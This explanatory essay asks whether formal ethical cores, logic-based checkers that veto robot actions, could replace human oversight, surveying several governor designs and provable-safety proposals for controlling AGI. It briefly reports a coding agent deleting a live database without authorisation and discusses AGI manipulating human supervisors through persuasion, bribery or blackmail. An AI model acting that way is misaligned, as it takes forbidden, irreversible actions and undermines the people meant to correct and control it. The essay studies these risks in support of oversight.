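# Can formal ethical cores replace human oversight of high-stakes AI?

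## What is a formal ethical core, and which human oversight would it replace?

A formal ethical core is a software component that checks each action a machine proposes against moral or legal rules written in a formal logic, and blocks any action the rules do not allow. For example, a robot might work nights in a hospital's intensive care unit, where one patient depends on life support. The hospital's databases list five people who will soon die without new organs, and the robot's planning software proposes ending the life support so that surgeons can use the patient's organs. The core searches for a proof that the rules permit this, finds none, and blocks the action. When the software later proposes a dose of painkiller for another patient, the core finds a proof and the robot gives the dose. The robot does not consult a nurse or doctor about either decision.

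In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) introduced the idea using a ward much like this one. They wanted to know ahead of time that a powerful robot would behave ethically, so they proposed letting a robot act only where a proof shows the action to be "ethically permissible in a human-selected deontic logic". Deontic logics have operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. If such a component works, it raises the question of what the people who now supervise dangerous machines would still need to do.

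### The vocabulary of proof

A formal logic is an artificial language with a fixed alphabet, a grammar that determines which strings of symbols are formulas, and rules for deriving formulas from other formulas. In one such language, "Mary loves Tom" is written as Loves(mary, tom). The rules depend only on the form of the formulas, so a computer can apply them without understanding what "Loves" means.

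A proof is a chain of steps from premises to a conclusion, with each step justified by a rule. Bringsjord and colleagues give a small example, simplified here from their slightly longer proof by contradiction. It has two premises: Loves(mary, tom), and the general statement that for all x and y, if Loves(x, y) then Loves(y, x). Substituting Mary for x and Tom for y turns the general statement into "if Loves(mary, tom) then Loves(tom, mary)". Another rule, which allows the step from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q", then gives Loves(tom, mary). Without the general statement, no proof exists. A logician can show this with a counter-model, a situation in which the premises hold and the conclusion fails. In this case, Mary loves Tom and Tom does not love her. With both premises the proof is valid, but it is not evidence that any actual Tom loves Mary, since people do not always return love.

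A specification is the formal statement of what a system must or must not do. For the hospital robot, one line of it might be Ought(R1, not-term): robot R1 ought to see to it that nobody's life support ends. A world model is the formal description of the environment that a proof assumes to be accurate. In the hospital it would include the floor plan, and also truths so general that people never bother to state them, for instance that if one moment is later than a second, and the second later than a third, then the first is later than the third. The core reasons from all of this at once. In a simplified notation, where the sign ⊢ means "there is a proof from what stands on the left to what stands on the right", the robot may perform an action a only if

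Ethical code ∪ Facts about the hospital ∪ General truths ⊢ Permitted(a).

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, as modelled, meets its specification. Suppose a drug pump has settings of 0, 1 and 2 millilitres an hour, and a button that raises the setting by one step unless it is already 2. The specification is that the setting never exceeds 2. An engineer can prove this by working out what the button does from each of the three settings, because the model allows no other cases. The model does not include leaking valves, so the proof does not cover them.

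Real examples are larger but similar in kind. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes ETHAN, a program that chooses among emergency plans for an unmanned aircraft. Its developers used model checking, an automated search through the states a program can reach, to show that ETHAN selects a plan that violates an ethical principle only when every other available plan is worse. This check covers the whole program and happens before the aircraft relies on it. The hospital core carries out its proofs at the time of each action, and a design can use both methods.

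### Where people stand

Human oversight takes several forms, and writers have used the same terms for different ones. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies them by what would happen if the person did nothing. When a person is "in the loop", the system's decision can't take effect without a human contribution. A person whose signature is required is therefore in the loop even if they sign everything. When a person is "on the loop", the system goes ahead by default, but the person can prevent or change the result. An older scale of automation puts these positions at adjacent levels, although they differ in what happens if the human doesn't respond. At one level, the computer acts only if the human approves; at the next, it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time.

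A person can also shape what a machine does without being present when it acts. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car, which may ask the driver to confirm each lane change (a gate) and let her override its choice of route (a switch). Emergency braking happens too fast for either, but someone can set the distance at which the brakes engage beforehand and change it after seeing how the car behaves. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory oversight. Periodic review also affects only future decisions, because the supervisor reads logs of decisions already made. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for organising oversight, lists actions such reviewers can take, including retraining a model, narrowing the conditions of its use, and suspending it pending investigation.

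For formal cores, the distinction that matters is between action-time and design-time oversight, which cuts across these terms. Action-time oversight means that a person approves, monitors or can stop a system's actions while it runs. Design-time oversight means that people choose, review and revise the rules and assumptions on which it runs. The supervisor who reads the logs and then rewrites a rule is doing design-time oversight, even if the system keeps running while she does it. Baum and Laux would draw the line differently, since they reserve the word "design" for choices that nobody can revisit during the system's life. They are right that revision matters, because rules that people set once and never review get very little oversight of any kind.

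Opinion differs on which of the two matters more. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), treats real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind, because it is the last chance to step in before a decision takes effect. That chance is harder to use with AI agents, systems that plan and carry out long sequences of steps by themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve every action once these sequences grow long and complex, and should instead make decisions at points chosen according to the risk. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. She gains little by delegating if she approves each reply, but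 if she looks only at overall patterns, she may learn of a breach of confidence long after it happened. They propose that she set rules in advance, including when the agent must come back to her, and revise them after inspecting what it did. They present this as a complement to live intervention, not a replacement for it.

### The substitution claim, weaker and stronger

The weaker form of the substitution claim is that a proven formal ethical core makes action-time oversight unnecessary. Nobody would need to approve the robot's injections, watch it work or be ready to switch it off. People would still write the rules and change them when they turn out badly. In the terms recorded in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), people would be out of the loop but still in command, because they would determine how the system functions at a high level.

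The stronger form of the claim is that a formal ethical core can also replace design-time oversight, so that no person needs to choose, review or revise the rules, perhaps because a machine could work out the right ones, or because some set of rules is good enough to leave alone for ever. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, reject this for any AI system that is meant to serve human purposes. They argue that human judgement can move from running the system to designing it, and that machines can take over routine checks, but that the authority to set and revise the system's purposes stays with people or their institutions. The two forms need to be considered separately, because someone can accept the weaker one and find the stronger one absurd.

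### What the original proposal kept for people

The Rensselaer group proposed its logic-based ("logicist") approach in 2005 and 2006, partly in reply to Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who had predicted that powerful machines would escape moral control. The lecture slides *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!* (Bringsjord, 2006) describe the procedure. Human overseers first select an ethical theory, principles and rules. Someone then formalises the selection in a deontic logic, and programmers mechanise that logic. From then on, every action must be provably permissible under this formalised version of the overseers' choice, with proofs that people can read in ordinary English.

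The hospital example shows how much depends on that choice. Bringsjord and colleagues consider four candidate codes for two robots. Code J obliges the first robot to end its patient's life support to obtain the organs. J-star adds that the second robot must delay an expensive painkiller to save money. Code O forbids the delay, and O-star adds that the first robot must keep the life support running. For each code, an automated prover looks for a proof that the best outcome follows, in which one patient stays on life support and the other gets pain relief. Only O-star yields such a proof. Code O fails because it has no rule about life support. The prover would work equally well for a hospital that had adopted J, where the robot would have a proof that it ought to end a life. The patient's safety depends on the overseers, who the paper says will "(hopefully!)" have required O-star.

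Bringsjord and colleagues also require human help while the robots are working. If the automated methods fail to produce a verdict, the robots must suspend their behaviour and consult a team of human overseers, who settle the matter using interactive reasoning software. For this reason, the group chose a style of proof that people can follow over a seemingly faster alternative that they considered impenetrable to almost everyone. Bringsjord wrote more bluntly in his slides that human help is necessary "because machines are such dim reasoners". The original proposal therefore falls slightly short of even the weaker substitution claim. It moves people from routinely approving actions to choosing a code at design time, but still relies on them at action time when the logic cannot settle a case.

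### High stakes, and the premises the claim needs

"High-stakes" covers uses in which a wrong action can kill people or do irreversible damage, possibly before anyone can step in. Weapons and medicine were the original examples, but the term also covers transport, power grids, water supplies, and AI agents with access to systems that others depend on. In transport, the EDPS cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic stabiliser system pushed the nose down unexpectedly and contributed to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. Among AI agents, Li and colleagues cite a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database without authorisation when no changes were allowed. Advocates of formal ethical cores aim at these uses, and Bringsjord and colleagues hold that the need for a guarantee grows with the stakes.

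The weaker claim holds for such uses only if each of the following is true.

1. People can state the rules. Someone must be able to say what is permitted, forbidden and obligatory in the machine's line of work. Bringsjord and colleagues accept the condition, and call their approach "impotent" where humans cannot formulate a code. They advise against deploying robots in life-or-death situations of that sort.

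2. The formulas mean what those people meant. Dennis and Fisher see room for error both in expressing rules that reflect human values and in programming a machine to follow the rules as stated.

3. The world model fits the world, and the sensors supply it with correct facts. An early "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons, built at the Georgia Institute of Technology, vetoes attacks that break the laws of war. As Dennis and Fisher report, its designers called accurate recognition of targets a major assumption of their research, and their test scenarios supplied the necessary information up front.

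4. The core reaches its verdict in time. Bringsjord and colleagues guessed that a core would reason over no more than about four million formulas, which they thought manageable for the software of 2006. Twelve years later Dennis and Fisher found that most of the systems they surveyed had compromised somewhere on speed.

5. The verdict binds the machine. There must be no route to action that bypasses the core, and the trusted base must work, meaning everything that has to be right for the proof to hold in practice but that nobody has proved, such as the hardware, the sensors and the program that checks the proofs. The hospital example simply assumes that the robots carry out their most stringent obligations.

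6. The rules cover whatever situation arises, or else it is safe to stop. A cleaning robot can wait while people confer. A robot halfway through an operation may not be able to.

7. Blocking forbidden actions is the only thing that people at action time were needed for. If their presence also settles who answers for harm, even a core that never errs leaves that job undone.

The stronger claim needs all of these and a further premise, that no person has to hold the authority to set or change the rules. Mathematics alone may not be able to establish that premise. Li and colleagues present several theorems about what a machine can certify from its own records, but they treat the question of who may revise a system's goal as normative and leave it outside the theorems.

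## How does such a core decide whether an action is permitted?

The hospital core blocks any action that it cannot prove permissible. Researchers have since built other separate checkers with a veto, using quite different tests. One searches for contradictions among a robot's duties, another checks whether a traditional moral doctrine excuses a killing, a third works through a checklist drawn from the laws of war, and a fourth simulates who would get hurt. The test determines what information the checker needs and what anyone could prove about it.

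### The ethical substrate

*Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2015) opens with a story set in 2084. A healthcare company runs humanoid robots that look after dying patients. To make them more sympathetic, it buys an empathy module called COLT from a start-up and installs it after a quick approval. One robot cares for a man with leukaemia who has at most three months to live and whose six-year-old daughter will probably end up on the streets. The robot finds, among his belongings, an old television drama in which a chemistry teacher with terminal cancer makes and sells methamphetamine to provide for his family. COLT selects the same course of action, though nobody wrote a malicious program. The robots had lost their costlier ethical controls years before, and the remaining safeguards covered only obvious and immediate harm,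 such as firing a loaded gun at someone.

Their remedy is an "ethical substrate", a layer of the robot's operating system between the sensors and motors below and the reasoning modules above. Every plan from those modules has to pass through it. Ideally, the substrate also certifies each change to the software. Its position matters because people can remove the modules above it. A terrorist group that steals a military robot could delete an ethics module and keep the rest, much as drivers disable the speed limiters in their cars.

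The chapter explains the check in standard deontic logic. Ob(p) means that p is obligatory. Im(p), "p is impermissible", abbreviates Ob(¬p), where ¬ means "not". Anything neither obligatory nor impermissible is optional. Two principles do most of the work:

Ob(p) → ¬Ob(¬p)

If p → q is provable, then Ob(p) → Ob(q) is provable too.

In this logic, no one can have both a duty to do something and a duty not to do it. Anyone who has a duty also has a duty to do whatever it logically requires. This logic is known to produce paradoxes, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use it only as a first approximation.

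Each module M has a four-part description, which covers what it classifies as obligatory (M_OB), optional (M_OP) and impermissible (M_IM), and its knowledge and abilities (KB_M). Only the description has to be in logic. The module may be a neural network or may even choose at random. The description could be supplied with the module, or software might construct it automatically, though the chapter does not demonstrate automatic construction. All the steps that follow depend on the description being accurate.

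A cautious engineer without a substrate would check the modules one at a time. Writing ⊥ for a contradiction, the engineer asks whether

KB_Robot ∪ KB_M ∪ M_OB ∪ M_OP ∪ M_IM ⊢ ⊥

and rejects the module if the answer is yes. The substrate instead pools the descriptions of all the modules (M, N and so on) and adds the robot's own obligations, options and prohibitions:

KB_Robot ∪ R_OB ∪ R_OP ∪ R_IM ∪ (KB_M ∪ M_OB ∪ M_OP ∪ M_IM) ∪ (KB_N ∪ N_OB ∪ N_OP ∪ N_IM) ∪ … ⊢ ⊥

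A simplified version of the story shows the difference. A care robot looks after a poor patient. COLT supplies the robot with a duty, and an information-gathering module called GEN supplies it with facts. In the formulas, ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Care means the robot takes care of the patient's needs, and Poor means the patient needs money. Pay means the robot gives the patient money, and Funds means it has money to give. Deal means the robot sells drugs, Alternative means it does some other, legal activity, and Crime means it acts illegally.

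- COLT's obligations: Ob(Care)
- GEN's knowledge: Poor; ¬Alternative
- The robot's own knowledge:
  - Care
  - (Care ∧ Poor) → Pay
  - Pay → Funds
  - Funds → (Deal ∨ Alternative)
  - Deal → Crime
- The robot's prohibitions: Crime

Both modules pass when the engineer checks them separately. COLT's check contains the duty of care but not the patient's poverty, which only GEN has recorded, so nothing follows about money. GEN's check does contain the poverty, and a prover could get from there to drug-selling. But the ban on illegal acts belongs to the robot and not to GEN, so the check contains nothing for that conclusion to contradict. The joint check has all the pieces:

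1. The robot takes care of the patient's needs, and the patient needs money, so the robot gives money.
2. To give money, it must have money.
3. To have money, it must sell drugs or do some other, legal activity.
4. No other legal activity is open to it, so it sells drugs.
5. Selling drugs is an illegal act.
6. The designers forbid illegal acts. Contradiction.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord ran SNARK, an existing theorem prover, on these premises, and it found the contradiction. The premises list Care as both a fact and a duty, so the prover in effect starts from the assumption that the robot will do what COLT requires and derives the consequences.

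A contradiction shows that the premises cannot all be true, but not which one to remove. If it appears while someone is installing a module, the substrate can discard the module. Otherwise, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest isolating a minimal set of conflicting premises and restoring consistency with as few changes as possible. Their own example shows that counting changes is not enough, because deleting either the ban on illegal acts or the premise Poor takes one change, yet the first gives a robot that deals drugs and the second a robot that overlooks its patient's poverty. Somebody has to rank the premises beforehand, so the repair depends on oversight at design time.

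In 2015 the substrate was still a proposal, because the Rensselaer laboratory had no operating-system access to healthcare or military robots. With roboticists at Tufts University, the group was instead building an add-on that the robot's software calls when a situation looks ethically charged. A fast, shallow layer checks the case first. If that layer flags it, a second layer compares it with past decisions, and harder cases go on to two slower, more expressive logics. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that this design fails their own requirement, because plans that don't look ethically charged never reach the ethical layers. They also want the substrate itself to be formally verified, but complain that very few people have the training to do it.

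### A gun that checks its user's reasons

Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, apply the same kind of reasoning to people's actions. They imagine an AI that locks any gun whose use would be unethical. In their retelling of the mass shooting at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, the attacker's rifle locks in the car park, while the guns of the officers who confront him still fire. The logic therefore has to distinguish permissible killings from impermissible ones.

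For this they use the doctrine of double effect, a traditional principle behind the ethics of self-defence and just war. Roughly, the doctrine allows someone to cause harm as a side effect of doing good, but not as the means of doing it. In their version an agent's action complies with the doctrine if and only if it meets every one of these clauses:

- C1: The action is not forbidden. It ranks as morally neutral or better in a given hierarchy of actions.
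- C2: Its net benefit exceeds some positive amount γ.
- C3a: The agent intends only the good effects.
- C3b: The agent does not intend any of the bad effects.
- C4: The bad effects are not a means to the good effects.
- C5: If there are bad effects, the agent would rather that the situation were different and the action unnecessary.

The fifth clause concerns what the agent would prefer if things were otherwise. It doesn't follow from the others, and counterfactual reasoning is computationally hard, so Bringsjord and colleagues left the clause for future work.

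They also had to tell a machine why killing is wrong, and their answer is that it prevents the victim from achieving any of his or her remaining goals. The central definition says that x prevents y from achieving a goal g by action a when x knows that y wants and intends to achieve g, x knows that y intends a step that will achieve it unless x interferes, x knows that a will block it, and x does a. Preventing people from achieving their goals is forbidden unless double effect overrides the ban. Taken literally, the definition doesn't cover someone who fires through a wall without knowing that anyone is behind it, the kind of gap that is easier to see in a formula than in prose.

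In the first simulation, an attacker tries to shoot an innocent person. The group's theorem prover, ShadowProver, proves that he ought not to fire and finds no proof that the doctrine of double effect excuses him, so the gun locks. This took less than a second on an Apple laptop. In the second, a shot would kill the attacker and save four law enforcement officers. The prover took three seconds to show that the doctrine permits the shot and that the gun must not lock. These times are encouraging for a proof of concept with only a few formulas, but three seconds is long for an officer under fire. The first result also rests partly on a failure to find an excuse. In a logic this expressive, a search may fail only because the prover needed longer, so a gun that locks whenever the prover finds no excuse in time would sometimes block an officer's justified shot.

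Getting the necessary information is a bigger obstacle than speed. Bringsjord and colleagues require that the AI be able to learn whether the person's action is forbidden and what the person intends. If two people aim the same rifle at the same man, C3 may distinguish between them only by their intentions, which no sensor can detect directly. The logic has an operator for intention, but a prover can use only the statements it is given. Clause C4 likewise requires somebody to decide in advance whether the attacker's death or his inability to shoot is what saves the officers.

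The paper anticipates two practical objections. Some manufacturers would leave the AI out, so the guarding system might have to watch from outside the weapon, through sensors spread across a city. Hackers would try to remove the AI, so it should sit in hardware that nobody can alter, as in the substrate proposal. The paper also argues that the AI should not simply enforce the law, because it should stay ethically correct where local laws are "wildly divergent from standard Occidental ethical theories". Whoever picks the ethical theory therefore makes a large decision. The paper's less ambitious example, a car that shuts down when its driver is drunk, avoids most of these difficulties because the car has to estimate blood alcohol but doesn't have to judge anyone's motives.

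### The ethical governor for armed robots

Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology named its ethical governor after James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines within a safe range. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes the design and a prototype. The governor sits at the end of the robot's chain of control and checks any lethal action before it reaches the weapon.

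First, an evidence module turns sensor readings and mission data into logical statements, for instance that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty, or that the target is inside the designated kill zone. A second module compares these statements with two lists. The prohibitions come mainly from the laws of war and stay in the robot's long-term memory. The obligations come from the rules of engagement for the particular mission. One prohibition, which protects cultural property, has this logical form:

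TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

If that statement is true, the robot may not fire. Overall, the robot may use lethal force only if every prohibition is false and at least one obligation is true. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) explains the second condition. The mission's rules must require the attack, not just permit it, because this makes it easier to say afterwards who authorised it. The hospital core, by contrast, needs only a proof that an action is permitted.

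An attack that passes the earlier checks must also be proportionate. The governor starts with the most effective weapon and finds the release positions from which it would neutralise the target. It discards any that would break a prohibition, estimates the harm from each of the others, and keeps the one with the least. If that harm is still too great for the military importance a human has assigned to the target, the governor repeats the process with a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, the robot does not fire. The law of war leaves proportionality to judgement, but the governor determines it by comparing estimates of harm and military importance.

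The design involves people mostly before the mission. A "responsibility advisor" shows the operator every obligation that could lead to lethal force, with an explanation, and the operator must tick a box to accept each one. It also shows similar earlier missions and what ethicists thought of them. Changing the constraints that encode the laws of war requires two separate authorisations.

During the mission, a human can override a constraint that is stopping the robot from acting, but the robot can never override one itself. Arkin and his co-authors have in mind the philosopher Michael Walzer's case of an imminent catastrophe, in which a leader breaks the laws of war and bears the guilt. The system warns the person and requires them to explicitly accept responsibility. According to the technology writer Paul Hyman, Arkin also planned for a message to go to military lawyers for review, hoping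 to discourage illegal attacks. This form of oversight is unusual because it lets the machine do what its core forbids, whereas supervisors normally stand by to stop a machine.

Another component, which Arkin compares to guilt, adjusts the robot after mistakes. If an attack does more damage than the governor predicted, the component makes the robot less likely to use the weapon again in similar circumstances, and eventually the robot stops firing altogether.

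The evidence for the governor comes from demonstrations in simulation. Arkin told Weng (2017), in the interview *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that the prototype proved a concept and "was not intended to be fielded". He would restrict such systems to narrow tasks, such as clearing a building, because a designer can pick out the laws relevant to those tasks but nobody can yet write down the full set of laws. His group later rebuilt the governor to watch conversations between Parkinson's patients and their carers and to step in when, for example, someone starts shouting. By 2017 the group was testing that version on volunteers aged 50 or over.

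### The consequence engine

Alan Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built a core, called a consequence engine, that simulates each action open to the robot, predicts what will happen to everyone nearby, and compares the results. It contains no list of forbidden actions. In the test case, a human is walking towards a hole in the ground. The robot normally avoids bumping into people, but it may bump into the human if they would otherwise fall.

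The human and the robot each get a score for every possible outcome: 0 for staying safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into the hole. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses among the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action that gives the human the lowest score. Suppose the human will fall if the robot drives on or stands still, but will collide with the robot if it crosses the human's path. The human's scores are 10, 10 and 4, so the robot crosses the human's path.

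The Bristol group tried this on e-pucks, which are small, fairly simple robots, with other e-pucks standing in for humans. With one "human" in danger, the robot diverted it every time. With two, it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%, so it saved neither in about four runs out of ten. The rule was the same throughout, but the results varied with noise, which "human" moved first, and whether the robot had time to reach them.

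These were tests, and Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, wanted proofs. They rewrote the engine as a filter. Let S(h, a) be the sum of the severity scores that the simulator predicts for party h if the robot does a. From a set of actions A, the filter keeps

{a ∈ A : S(h, a) ≤ S(h, a′) for every other a′ ∈ A}

The core filters the robot's possible actions first for the humans and then for the robot. The robot then picks the remaining action that brings it closest to its goal.

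A model checker then explored the program's possible executions. The physical world has too many states for this, so Dennis and colleagues put the robot and two humans on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. The robot could reach any square in one move, and each human had a 50% chance of stepping towards the hole each turn. The checker proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fall in, because they sometimes do, but it did prove a weaker statement for each human: if the robot believes that the human is in danger and that it has a safe path to the human, it never comes to believe that the human has fallen in.

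A second, probabilistic model checker found that the first human never falls and that the second falls with a probability of 0.71875. The robot always moved first to a far corner, the safe square nearest its goal. From there, the hole lay between it and the second human whenever that human needed help. The robot still kept its guarantee, which applied only when it had a safe path.

They also checked the engine independently of any particular world. The test environment offered four abstract actions and assigned each an arbitrary subset of four outcomes: human in hole, robot in hole, human in collision, robot in collision. That gives 2¹⁶, or 65,536, combinations. In all of them, the engine selected an action that would put the human in the hole only if every other action would too. This is because an action without a fall scores at most 4 for harm to the human and an action with one scores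 at least 10, so the filter cannot choose the fall over an action that avoids it. By a similar theorem, the engine selects an action that drops the robot in the hole only if each alternative does the same or harms a human.

These theorems establish that the engine ranks predicted outcomes as its designers intended, but they assume the predictions are correct. Dennis and colleagues list other limits. The engine looks only one action ahead, so it can choose an action that leaves only bad options. It treats an outcome as equally bad in every context. Because humans always come first, it cannot let a robot move slightly too close to someone to avoid being destroyed. Its priorities are set from outside, so it would apply bad ones just as reliably.

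### The governors of 2026

Newer designs keep the separate checker and often replace the logic with learned or numerical estimates. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, present a governor for robot arms. A small language model, trained on short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, reads a description of the arm's task and estimates the probability p that the task is unsafe. The governor then computes

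Risk = 0.6 × p + 0.2 × uncertainty + 0.2 × variance

and sends the arm to a safe pose if the risk reaches a set threshold. Uncertainty here is 1 minus the probability of the likelier verdict, and variance measures how far apart the probabilities of the two verdicts are. With only two verdicts, these terms work against each other, since the variance is highest when the model is most certain.

In validation the model classified 72–73% of cases correctly. It caught 866 ethically sensitive cases and passed 419 as acceptable, so it missed about a third. That is not conservative in the usual sense, although the paper describes the governor as a conservative safety filter. During training, the model's error on new examples grew while its error on the training examples shrank, a sign that it was memorising. The model takes a sentence about the task as input and doesn't detect whether a hand is in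 the way. The threshold is the only explicit rule in the published algorithm, so this governor is not a formal ethical core in the sense used here, and there is no proof that an action it allows is permissible.

Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, trace their design back to Arkin's governor and the consequence engine. Each norm i becomes a function φᵢ that is zero or more when an action respects the norm and negative when it does not. The total violation, weighted by the importance αᵢ of each norm, is

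Ψ(u) = Σ αᵢ × max(0, −φᵢ(u))

Given the action u₀ that the robot's own controller proposes, the filter substitutes the action u that minimises

‖u − u₀‖² + η × Ψ(u)

The first term keeps the correction small, and η sets how heavily violations count. Batzorig and colleagues prove that Ψ is zero exactly when an action satisfies all the norms. They also prove that a best correction exists under mild conditions, and that giving violations more weight in long-run planning never increases the total expected violation.

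The corrected action can still be unacceptable. Suppose a controller proposes a speed of 2, the only norm is a limit of 1, and α is 1. With η set at 1, the filter lowers the speed to 1.5, which still breaks the limit, whereas Arkin's governor would have refused the action outright. The filter lowers the speed to 1 only if η is at least 2.

In the main experiment, four simulated agents cross a shared space. Without the filter, they come too close to each other in 18.7% of time steps. Filtering each agent by its own norms reduces this only to 17.9%. Adding norms for pairs of agents reduces it to 3.1%, and adding a norm for the whole group reduces it to 2.4%, while the share of completed tasks falls from 96.4% to 91.5%. The care robot example shows the same problem in logic, where two modules pass when checked separately but fail when checked together. Batzorig and colleagues assume that someone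 can specify the norms in advance, but acknowledge that in practice norms may be disputed or change.

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) relies more on explicit reasons. It separates a moral module, which works out symbolically which courses of action are permissible, from a decision module, which pursues the goal within those limits. A "moral advisor", who may be a human overseer or a committee of experts, sits outside both modules. When the system misbehaves, the advisor says what it should have done and why, and the moral module updates its rules. If the advisor is human, design-time oversight continues for as long as the system runs.

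### Which designs have run on robots

The designs differ greatly in how far they have got beyond paper.

| Design | How it decides | Where it has run |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical substrate | Looks for a contradiction among all modules' duties and facts | On paper, apart from a theorem prover's run on the drug-selling example |
| Gun-locking AI | Proves that firing is forbidden, then looks for an excuse under double effect | Two simulations |
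| Arkin's governor | Checks prohibitions, obligations and proportionality | Simulation; a healthcare version in tests with volunteers |
| Consequence engine | Simulates outcomes and ranks them | Real e-puck robots, and later Nao humanoids |
| Robot-arm governor | Compares a learned risk score with a threshold | Simulation |
| Mechanical conscience | Makes the smallest correction that a penalty justifies | Simulation |

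Dennis and Fisher report that the later consequence engine, which ran on Nao robots, evaluated only a sample of the possible actions. The Rensselaer group has also used real robots. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, a set of lecture slides by Bringsjord and Giancola (2019), reproduces a paper that demonstrates a logical model of weakness of will on two robots, in a scenario involving the temptation to break the principles of just war.

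Even for the consequence engine, no single program has been both tested on a physical robot and formally verified. The program that ran on the e-puck robots was written in Python and added up weighted scores, including one for progress towards the goal. Dennis and colleagues proved their theorems about a new program, written for a Java-based model checker, that ranks outcomes by strict priority. That program has only moved a robot around a grid of 25 squares.

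## Why would anyone trust a proof over a human supervisor?

Formal ethical cores have run in simulations and on a few small robots, so their advocates can't yet point to a safety record. They argue instead that proof has strengths no supervisor can match, and that people are bad at supervising machines. The second claim has good evidence, but that evidence supports formal cores less directly than it may seem to.

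### The advantages of proof

One argument is that a formal core can act faster than a person. A supervisor may press the stop button a second too late, while a computer can apply a short rule in a few thousandths of a second. Longer chains of reasoning take more time (the gun-locking AI needed three seconds), so a core has this advantage only if its designers keep it small.

A person can also closely watch only a few robots at once. A hospital group with a thousand robots would need either hundreds of supervisors on every shift or supervisors who each glance at many robots. But the group could copy a formal ethical core onto every robot at almost no cost.

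Given the same premises, every copy of a core would also reach the same verdict, whoever the patient is and whether a night shift is starting or ending. People are often less consistent. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites several studies in which American judges made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same algorithmic risk score.

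A proof can also cover every case in its model, though none outside it. A supervisor sees only the cases that arise, and a tester tries a sample of those that might. Suppose a controller has 60 on/off inputs. That gives about 10¹⁸ combinations, and a tester who tried a million of them every second would need more than 36,000 years. A proof can cover them all by reasoning about the rule that handles them, much as algebra shows that (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² without anyone trying out numbers.

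Finally, a human supervisor can give in to persuasion, bribes, threats or sustained pressure. A program that checks proofs accepts valid ones and rejects everything else, however persuasive. This difference matters most when the AI under supervision is good at persuasion.

### The argument that only proof can control advanced AI

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, apply these points to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's. They assume that some AGIs will be hostile or belong to hostile people, and that these systems will eventually outdo the best human hackers and manipulators. They start from the fact that no AGI, however intelligent, can produce a valid proof of a false theorem or do something provably impossible.

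The proposal relies on the fact that a proof can be much easier to check than to find. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, so finding a valid one can be extremely hard, but a program of about 300 lines can check the proofs in MetaMath, a large library of formal mathematics. People could therefore let an AI they don't trust write both a program and a proof that the program meets its specification, and run the program only if a trusted checker accepts the proof. The AI's motives wouldn't matter, as long as it didn't write the checker.

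Tegmark and Omohundro also expect AI to get much better at finding proofs, partly by breaking large problems into smaller ones. If a proof of length 2n takes about 2²ⁿ attempts to find, two separate proofs of length n take only 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. When n is 20, splitting the proof reduces the number of attempts from about a trillion to about two million. This reduction depends on a person or program finding a good place to split the problem.

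They then extend the idea from software to physical devices. Hardware would run only programs that came with a valid proof of safety. A drone, a DNA synthesiser or a chip factory would act only after secure hardware had checked that the action met a formal contract. In their example, a terrorist group wants to use AGI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it and spread it with drones. The design software, the processors, the synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof that the group could not supply.

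People are a weak point in the control of nuclear weapons. Military personnel currently carry out launch rules kept in classified manuals, and Tegmark and Omohundro think an AGI could probably manipulate them through persuasion, bribery or blackmail. They also note that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. They would replace the discretion of small groups with precisely specified conditions enforced by tamper-proof hardware, which is the weaker substitution claim applied to nuclear weapons.

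Tegmark and Omohundro call provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI", and they base the word "only" on Gödel's completeness theorem, a different result from his more famous incompleteness theorem. It says that if a statement holds in every situation that fits the premises, it can be proved from them. So if there is no proof of safety, at least one situation fits the premises and is unsafe. Similarly, "Mary loves Tom" doesn't prove that Tom loves Mary, because there is a possible case in which he doesn't. Tegmark and Omohundro add that a computer has only finitely many states. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, something could violate it, and that a powerful AGI may well find out how.

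This argument works when engineers have described the machine completely. If their description leaves something out, the unsafe situation it allows may be one that could never occur. For example, if the engineers' model of the drug pump omitted the button's upper limit, they couldn't prove that the setting never exceeds 2, even though the pump itself would be safe. Failing to find a proof after a long search also doesn't show that none exists. The argument shows only that anyone who wants a guarantee, rather than good odds, needs a proof of some kind.

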